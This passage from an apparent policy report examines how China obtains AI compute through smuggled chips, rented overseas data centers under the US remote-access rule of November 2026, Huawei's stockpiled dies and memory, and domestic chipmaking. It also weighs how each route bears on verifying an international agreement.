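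The mix of chips explains much of the gap. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation and the rest were A100s, while the Hopper share in the CNAS model is about 67%. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, without adjusting for chip type. For 2025, Epoch assumes that roughly half the chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. Epoch also counts more chips in 2025, 280,000 compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000.

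These differences are small compared with the estimates' uncertainty intervals. Grunewald and Fist's interval runs from fewer than 20,000 chips to almost 800,000. The three estimates are also derived from one another, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of one document, the Supermicro indictment.

The CNAS model shows how hard it was to predict how chips would be smuggled. Grunewald and Fist considered two routes, through many shell companies buying small lots from resellers and through a few cloud providers buying in bulk and diverting part of their stock. They gave a 75% chance that only the small-lot route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They assumed each cloud provider would order no more than 100,000 chips a year, to avoid publicity,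 and divert at least 40% of them. Megaspeed, with 37% of its chips missing after about three years of imports, comes close to that pattern. Bulk purchases now dominate Epoch's list, although many took place in 2025.

As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers had about 1,200 GPUs on average and those offering cards had about 400. If the other sellers had as many, the total would be roughly 100,000 GPUs. Some listings were surely fake, and the largest sellers probably had no need to advertise.

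Earlier estimates were much lower. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) put the likely number of chips smuggled in 2023 in the hundreds, or possibly the low thousands. It warned that an organised effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, because demand would grow, the gap between legal and banned chips would widen, and there would be more chips to divert. The same team gave a 50% chance that such an effort would exceed 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

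### Evidence since the April estimate

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on vendors or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 to 107,000 accelerators.

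This gap is large, and it fits an estimate of several hundred thousand chips across all routes better than one of a few tens of thousands. But a gap like this can also arise without smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they believe the goods are going, so servers that passed through Hong Kong could appear in only one set of figures. Some of the servers may also have been ordinary ones without accelerators.

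Other new evidence concerns the cases in Epoch's list. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and claimed to have identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia has not published how many it found in those warehouses, and two of the eight data-center operators it had listed as visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If none of the missing chips went to China, the result of the hand calculation above at a 25% detection rate falls from about 610,000 H100e to 430,000.

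A second report suggests the opposite. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, and that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China as a result. Some of these may be the same chips as Megaspeed's, and some may have arrived in 2026. But if the report is right, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch's median for the entire trade, and most smuggling was still undiscovered when Epoch made its estimate, which is consistent with the assumed 25% rate.

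Searches of public documents find almost none of the smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Together these amount to perhaps 400 accelerators, less than 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate. Interceptions are also small. In October 2026 Malaysia stopped a shipment of AI servers labelled as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At Epoch's estimated rate for 2025 of about 770 chips a day, smugglers would replace a shipment of that value in less than half a day.

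There appears to be no public estimate for 2026 yet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of its research, still gave the April figures in November. Arrests, Malaysia's permit requirement and the exposure of the two biggest suspected suppliers should have reduced smuggling. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, so legal supply has hardly eased demand. Blackwells remain banned, and limits on renting give buyers another reason to smuggle. It is unclear which set of effects was stronger.

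The chips already in China matter less as the rest of the world adds more. Epoch AI finds that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which helps make Google's accelerators, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, three times Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

### What one hidden program could have obtained

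No single buyer had all of the smuggled chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The chips were divided among many companies and universities, so each had much less. A program that wanted 10,000 chips would need only about 2% of the total, but at 200 or 300 chips an order, it would have to place 33 to 50 orders. The largest broker deals on Epoch's list range from about 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

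Direct access to a bulk supplier would make smuggling far easier. Russia, which is under sanctions, is a useful comparison because its market is smaller than China's. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg investigation that found an Indian pharmaceutical company had supplied Russia with nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months.

The program would also have to collect matching chips. Under Epoch's assumptions, Blackwells made up half of the chips smuggled in 2025 but nearly three quarters of the compute. A buyer who took whatever chips were available would have a mixed cluster and lower utilisation. ChinaTalk also says it is unclear how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters without Nvidia's service.

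Price would have been a minor obstacle. In the cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median smuggled chip cost about 1.3 times its recommended price and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI estimates the usual multiple at 1.5 to 2. These modest mark-ups suggest that smugglers could meet most of the demand, so a government willing to pay five times the normal price might have obtained considerably more chips.

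Smugglers could work cheaply because enforcement was weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. It spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimate the smugglers' gross profit at $900 million a year, assuming 100,000 chips sold at a 30% mark-up.

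Losses on this scale would be obvious in a system that registered every chip and checked some at random. CNAS gives the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip as

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where p is the desired confidence, N the number of missing chips and S the number registered. With 466,000 chips missing from a world stock of 20.2 million, about 100 inspections would give 90% confidence. For a program that had taken only 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 4,650, which is still a small number for an international agency.

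The method works only for chips that someone has registered and must produce on demand. The smuggled chips already in China would not be registered unless their owners declared them.

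## Renting chips abroad: Chinese use of overseas data centers and the US rule of November 2026

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which may provide nearly as much compute as smuggled chips. In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If smuggled chips are still about a third of the compute inside China, as Epoch estimated for the end of 2025, then Chinese companies rent roughly half a million H100e abroad. This figure is only a rough guide because the two estimates are nearly a year apart.

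### How remote training works

A developer who rents a cluster has to send it a program and the training data. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which a dedicated line of one gigabit per second can carry in under six days. Engineers can log in remotely during training. The finished model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which the same line can send back in about four and a half hours.

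Images and video take up far more space than text, so some developers carry their data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, which would hold about 2,400 accelerators if each server had eight. Network operators cannot detect this kind of transfer by measuring traffic, but customs officers can find the drives by searching luggage.

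Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case the cluster crashes. A tenant that sends these copies home can also resume training on other hardware if it loses access to the cluster, and would have to redo only the work since the last copy.

### Chinese companies' rentals

In one of the best-documented cases, the Shanghai AI company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in an Indonesian data center, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. At 2.5 H100e each, they equal about 5,750 H100e. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

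The largest Chinese companies rent more. Introl also describes a Tencent deal worth about $1.2 billion. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, the deal would pay for about 15,000 accelerators for three years. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

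Much of this capacity is in Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant data centers between Johor and Senawang had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh adds that the American government had mostly chosen this system, and had good reasons to, because the chips stayed outside China and American firms earned the money.

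### Why renting was lawful

American export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as hardware or downloadable software. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data center could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence.

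In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips to such data centers. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have set quotas on advanced chips for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the quotas never took effect.

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend export controls to cloud computing. It had not become law by early December. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, however, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought it or something similar would probably move forward.

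The H200 licensing rule of the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), restricts remote use of the chips sold under it. Exporters must list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The rule did not affect Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia.

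### What the November rule requires

The rule that did affect such rentals appeared on November 16, 2026 and took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. It does not reclassify renting chips as an export. The bureau decides each application on its merits.

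"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also works out to about 15,800 per GPU. INF Tech's cluster would be more than seven times the threshold.

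A tenant just below the threshold, with 760 H100s running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and nearly 10²⁵ in a year. That is small by the standards of the leading developers but enough to train a capable model. The rule does not limit how long a customer may rent.

The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

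Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes provisions that close other obvious gaps:

- An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- A data center that takes on covered customers later needs a licence then, even if it originally bought its chips for someone else.
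- Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the rule, however small their share of its value.

Data centers that already served covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators may face legal risk even for what they did before November.

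The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. The same accelerators can also train language models, so an operator who relies on the exemption has to trust the customer or monitor what it runs.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.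 The rule could still change, since the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

### Renting compared with owning

For a single training run, renting chips is much cheaper than buying smuggled ones. At $3 per accelerator-hour, renting 10,000 accelerators for 100 days costs $72 million. Buying the same number from smugglers at a 50% mark-up would cost about $600 million. The rent would take more than two years to exceed that purchase price, and it usually includes electricity, cooling and repairs.

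Renting also avoids most of the technical problems of a hidden program. The data center already has matching chips and installed network switches, and its operator can call the manufacturer when something breaks. A renter could start training within days of signing, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips might still be waiting for parts such as cables.

The company renting out the chips knows who signed the contract, which bank sent the money, and how much power the chips draw, which is around 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. It can often tell training from other uses without reading any of the customer's data. Training keeps all the chips busy day and night and produces heavy traffic between servers but little to the outside world, while the load on a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it.

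The data center's operator also has physical access to the machines. Unless the customer encrypts everything, a technician could copy the weights, or a local intelligence agency could order one to do so. Recent Nvidia chips make this harder because they can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. But the customer then relies on Nvidia's security and on certificates that prove the chip is genuine, which is awkward for a program hiding from American authorities. Encryption also doesn't hide the power draw or the contract.

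A program that buys smuggled chips faces the opposite risks. Smugglers may deliver late or cheat, but once the chips are running in the program's own building, no landlord can see them or cut them off. A program that needs one quick result might reasonably prefer to rent, but one that must last for years would have to worry about every change of landlord, law or foreign government if it rented.

### Small accounts and customer checks

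A tenant that wants to avoid attention could split its work among many small accounts. Whether this works depends on how often the chips have to exchange results.

A developer can test small models, generate synthetic training data or answer users' questions almost as well with a hundred separate accounts as with one large account, because the accounts barely need to communicate. Training one large model is much harder to split across accounts. Training a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 terabytes of memory for the weights and the running records used to adjust them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so an account would need about 200 H100s just to hold one copy of the model and these records.

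The accounts would then have to combine their results. Sending 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 27 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds and the accounts exchange results after every step, they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. Developers have methods that exchange results less often. Exchanging every 500 steps would cut the wait to about a quarter of the total time, at some risk to the model's quality.

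Dozens of tiny accounts would be nearly useless for a large run, but 14 accounts of about 715 H100s each might work. Together they would have about 10,000 chips, and each would be below the American threshold. If each account were with an unrelated operator, no operator would see more than one. The tenant's own connections between the sites might legally make them "linked data centers", but the operators would have no easy way to know.

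A single cloud company would be more likely to notice, because it could see that several new customers paid from related bank accounts, used identical software, started in the same week and sent each other huge files at regular intervals. Fourteen companies could find the same pattern only by comparing records, which competitors do not normally do.

The customer behind even one large account can be hard to identify. Gear Live asks how an operator in Thailand can know who is behind a customer when the name on the contract belongs to a Singaporean intermediary. The November rule addresses the legal part of this question by covering indirect access and requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China. Under American export law, an operator can also be liable if it deliberately avoids finding out.

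A check of company registers will find a parent company that the customer has declared. It may also reveal that a customer renting $100 million worth of compute has six employees and no product. It will not reveal that the owner on paper is a nominee who takes instructions from someone else. A careful program could also give its front company a real office, a plausible business and years of tax returns.

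The rule would also miss a program from a country outside its list, such as Brazil or Switzerland, because it does not require operators to ask what customers from those countries are training. Monitors of an international agreement would have to check the identity and computing work of every large customer, whatever its nationality.

### Whether the route can be switched off

Gear Live argues that renting makes a shipment ban easy to get around, because customers don't have to be near the hardware. This was largely true until November 2026. Chinese developers trained models on chips they could not have imported, paid close to the market price, and mostly broke no law.

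But a data center owner can cut off a rented cluster at once under American pressure, while American authorities have no such hold over smuggled servers already in China. The first weeks of the rule suggest that owners and their suppliers react quickly to this pressure. According to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, sellers offered thousands of B300s intended for data centers serving Chinese customers. Asian data centers looked for American customers, rental prices dipped, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

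Private companies applied some of this pressure before the rule. By November 9, Nvidia already required its cloud partners to meet a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Lenders have since grown cautious too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and capital markets "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

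The compute shortage seems to be hurting Chinese developers. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, says in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. Presumably, then, they can't easily buy their way around the rule.

These early reactions mostly concern new business, though. Existing tenants may be able to continue until February 17, which gives them 90 days. In that time, a tenant with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and take home the finished model's weights, which a later eviction would not recover.

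The United States also has only indirect power over the companies that own the data centers. It cannot turn off a server in Johor, but it can threaten to deny the owner its next shipment of chips. That threat is much stronger against a company that plans to expand than against one that already has all the chips it needs. Host governments therefore matter a great deal. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), Singapore said it would act against companies that broke its laws, but it was also discussing "trusted access" to chips for its own companies. A government that sympathised with the company renting the chips might neither scrutinize data centers more closely nor act against violators.

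Chips that rental companies no longer want may also end up with smugglers. Vendors in Shenzhen, China, were still offering B300 servers after the rule took effect, and one claimed to have Russian and Iranian customers as well. Rental companies can also divert chips themselves. Indonesian officials who raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary found server racks with no GPUs in them. If the rule pushes many chips from rented clusters into smuggling, the United States will find them harder to track. SemiAnalysis expects a milder change, in which Chinese developers train at home and use foreign data centers mainly to run finished models for their users. That work is easy to divide into rentals below the rule's threshold.

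Renting poses a different problem for an international agreement than smuggling does, because it hides how the chips are used rather than the chips themselves. Every accelerator could be in its registered place, with the right serial number, and pass any physical inspection while training a forbidden model for an unknown customer. Inspectors would have to rely on the data center operator's usage records, of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose, and on tests of whether the work matched the customer's description. An operator that wanted to keep its licence would have good reason to help them, but a state-owned operator in the violator's own country would have a strong incentive to falsify the records.

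## Stockpiling: Huawei's stored chips and memory

A buyer who stockpiles hardware before a ban can keep it, whereas a data center owner can evict a tenant. Huawei has the largest known stockpile, which consisted mostly of parts. It collected dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made mainly by Samsung, then assembled them into Ascend accelerators after the controls had cut off both sources.

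### Dies from TSMC

TSMC made Huawei's Ascend accelerators until American controls stopped it in 2020. It later made Ascend dies again for an intermediary, reportedly the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the purchases at about $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs on which a plant prints many dies at once.

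The technique resembles the one alleged in the Supermicro case, but TSMC had more to go on than a server maker does, because a chip manufacturer has the complete design. The orders came to light after TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator, and TSMC then stopped shipping, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In 2025 American officials were considering a $1 billion fine for TSMC. They had also adopted a rule requiring chipmakers to examine such orders more closely, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

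Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, that there were more than 2 million, a figure reported in its *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of more than 2.9 million.

The reported price of $500 million is consistent with either 2 million or 2.9 million working dies. Each die measures about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or about 4 million dies. Half of those dies would have to work to yield 2 million, and nearly three quarters to yield 2.9 million. Both rates are believable for a process that TSMC had been running for years.

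### Memory bought before the December 2024 controls

Huawei had months of warning before the US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the United States planned to restrict HBM sales to all of China. The Commerce Department announced the controls on December 2, and companies had until December 31 to comply fully.

Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks accumulated by China, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. That is a very large quantity for one month, so much of it must already have been in stock or in production. The figure comes from the analysts' own supply data, not from Samsung. It is at least consistent with industry sources telling CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM for a year or more of production.

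Samsung had spare memory because it had struggled to sell HBM to makers of Western accelerators. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. That can be true even if Huawei ended up with their memory, since Patel and colleagues describe Samsung selling HBM to other Chinese customers, who passed it on. Selling HBM to those customers was generally legal until the deadline.

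The memory cost far more than the dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the usual price at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks would cost between $2 billion and $4 billion.

Some HBM still arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied it attached to chips that did not work, and that this trade stopped after they exposed it. Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, which left time to order years' worth of equipment.

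### How many accelerators the parts could make

An Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, contains two dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks. The number of finished chips is therefore

packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

The packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after a plant joins the dies and memory. CSIS's industry sources put it at about 75%, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. Epoch also assumes that Huawei got 80% of China's 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million, and that other Chinese chip designers got the rest.

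| Dies | Stacks | Dies ÷ 2 | Stacks ÷ 8 | Finished 910Cs at 80% yield | Scarcer part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10.4 million | 1 million | 1.3 million | 800,000 | Dies |
| 2.9 million | 10.4 million | 1.45 million | 1.3 million | 1.04 million | Memory |

Whether dies or memory were the scarce part depends on how many dies Huawei had, which is disputed. If memory was scarce, another million dies would not have let Huawei finish any more accelerators. Memory became the limit in either case, because Huawei could also get dies from a Chinese plant but had almost no Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

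The table's results equal roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100e, counting each 910C as about 0.77 H100e. Epoch compares the two chips in 16-bit arithmetic because the 910C does not support the H100's 8-bit format. The total roughly matches Epoch's median estimate of the compute in all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, and Huawei got the parts for it through a handful of suppliers.

Epoch also estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had used the memory reserve to make about 300,000 910Bs, an older model with four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, so at an 80% yield Huawei would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks during 2026.

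Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei's foreign memory would run out by the end of that year. It seems to have lasted somewhat longer. In Epoch's model, this is partly because smuggled HBM replaced about 150,000 chips' worth of the reserve, though Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

### Finished chips bought before the bans

Stored parts are useful only to a company with a packaging plant. Most Chinese companies instead bought finished accelerators while they were legal. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s (versions of the A100 and H100 with slower interconnects) before the October 2023 update, and about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Together with a few AMD chips, these purchases are equivalent to about 460,000 H100s.

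The best-known buyer is High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded the AI company DeepSeek. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that it had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. High-Flyer had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centers. It wanted the chips for trading and research, and there is no sign that it foresaw the ban. But because the ban applied only to new sales, the purchase had the same effect as deliberate stockpiling. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 A100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in 100 days.

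The H20 shows how a late rush to stockpile can fail. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when the Trump administration halted exports. At Epoch's average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips, more than the estimated 325,000 sold in the last three months of 2024, even though the halt cut the quarter short. Yet when sales became possible again that summer, Nvidia still had several hundred thousand H20s to sell, according to Patel and colleagues. A buyer who waits until the last few weeks competes with everyone else who has heard the news, and its order may not be filled before sales stop.

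### What a reserve offers a hidden program

Once the goods are in storage, customs officers have no more shipments to intercept, and investigators have no brokers to arrest or landlord to question. The owner can test everything while the seller can still be reached, and can buy spares and network switches at the same time. Stored chips draw no power, so satellites that detect data centers by their heat will not find them until someone switches them on.

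A small program could draw on a large reserve without being noticed, because estimates of the reserve's size are uncertain. To finish 10,000 910Cs at an 80% yield, it would need 25,000 dies and 100,000 memory stacks, less than 1% of the highest estimate for each. The dies would come on a few hundred wafers, which fit in about 20 of the plastic carriers that chip plants use. Packaging the dies would be harder to conceal because it requires a specialised plant. A program that expected inspectors would therefore do better to finish the chips before inspections began.

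However, analysts were able to publish estimates of Huawei's reserve within months because a few companies had supplied nearly all of it. Huawei also needed enough stock for a commercial product. A state that wanted only one large cluster could buy much less. It could also begin earlier, since governments negotiate international agreements for years and largely in public, whereas the HBM controls came with only four months' warning.

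### How a fixed stock loses value

At Epoch's prices, computing power equivalent to one H100 cost about $38,000 with A100s, and costs about $25,000 with H100s and about $15,000 with Blackwell B200s. Power use per unit of computing has fallen too. Nvidia claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt.

Inefficient chips also raise a hidden program's risk of exposure. A site just below the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect would provide about 5,500 H100e if filled with A100s, or about 10,000 if filled with H100s. A program using A100s would therefore need nearly twice as many sites for the same compute.

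Stored parts can also become obsolete when newer chips cannot use them. Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs four memory stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each, so Huawei can put its stored 16-gigabyte stacks only into the older 910C.

The decline is fastest when measured against the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the growth of computing capacity as 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Suppose a country put away 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million. If growth continued at that rate, its share after *t* years would be 1% ÷ 2.6ᵗ:

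| End of year | World total (H100e) | Share of the stored 200,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 1% |
| 2026 | 52 million | 0.38% |
| 2027 | 135 million | 0.15% |
| 2028 | 352 million | 0.06% |
| 2030 | 2.4 billion | 0.008% |

The share halves about every nine months, even if no chips wear out. The last rows are less certain because they depend on the world being able to keep paying for such growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, the share in 2030 would be about 0.13%.

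This arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the stockpile keeps its absolute computing power. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100e could perform 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days in 2030, just as in 2026. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by about threefold a year according to an Epoch estimate cited by CSIS. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train a model that would originally have required nine times as much compute. If the danger lies in reaching a particular capability rather than overtaking the leaders, an old stockpile may become more dangerous over time.

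The other reason is that the table describes a world without an agreement. Huawei's reserve lost value because Nvidia's customers kept buying better chips. If an agreement stopped or sharply slowed accelerator production, a hidden stockpile with 1% of total compute would stay close to 1%, and it could be a much larger share of the compute still allowed for training large models. Stockpiling is therefore a better strategy for a country planning to break an agreement than it has been for one trying to keep up under export controls.

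### Whether sales records could expose a reserve

Public records can show roughly how many chips a country bought, but not who has them. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting its revenue among chip types and dividing each share by that chip's estimated price. This gives 2.54 million Blackwells sold outside China through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive announced 3 million. The difference of 460,000 is small for this kind of estimate, but it would fill 46 clusters of 10,000 chips each. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* also puts all Chinese buyers in one category.

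The manufacturers' own records are much better. TSMC should know how many dies it shipped to Sophgo, even though outsiders' estimates still differ by 900,000, and Nvidia can match serial numbers to its direct customers. Investigators have used company records to reconstruct old sales before. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty over $72 million in sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Some of those sales were six years old, though they did not involve AI chips.

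Such records are most reliable for the first sale. After that, a chip may pass through several resellers, and a government can refuse to let outsiders inspect its own companies' records. American export rules also generally require companies to keep records for only five years, so companies could discard those for A100s bought in early 2022 in 2027. Anyone drafting an agreement would therefore want manufacturers to start preserving their records long before it was signed.

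Inspectors could then compare the number sold with the number each country declared, but a gap would not prove that anyone was hiding chips. If a country had bought 198,000 A100s and declared 180,000, it could say that the other 18,000 had broken and been scrapped, which would be plausible for chips of that age. Inspectors could ask to see the remains, but an honest country that had thrown away its broken chips would have nothing to show either.

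## Domestic fabrication: Huawei, SMIC and whether a chip plant can be hidden

A state with its own chip plants can replace its stockpile of chips as it runs out. China has come closest to doing this under export controls. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the new dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will finish 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest depend on foreign memory or a slower kind.

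### From wafer to accelerator

A plant coats a 300-millimeter wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit onto the film. Etching machines cut the pattern into the layer underneath, and other machines fill the cuts with metal or insulator. The plant repeats this cycle dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. A tester then touches each die with fine needles to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer apart.

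A memory plant makes memory dies, grinds them to a few hundredths of a millimeter thick and stacks eight or more to make HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, whose fine wires connect them.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon for some older machines | Imported older machines, first domestic ones in production |
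| Etching and deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Imported machines and growing domestic makers |
| Inspection and testing | KLA, Advantest, Teradyne | Mostly imported machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Small quantities |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Experienced companies, many tools free of export controls |

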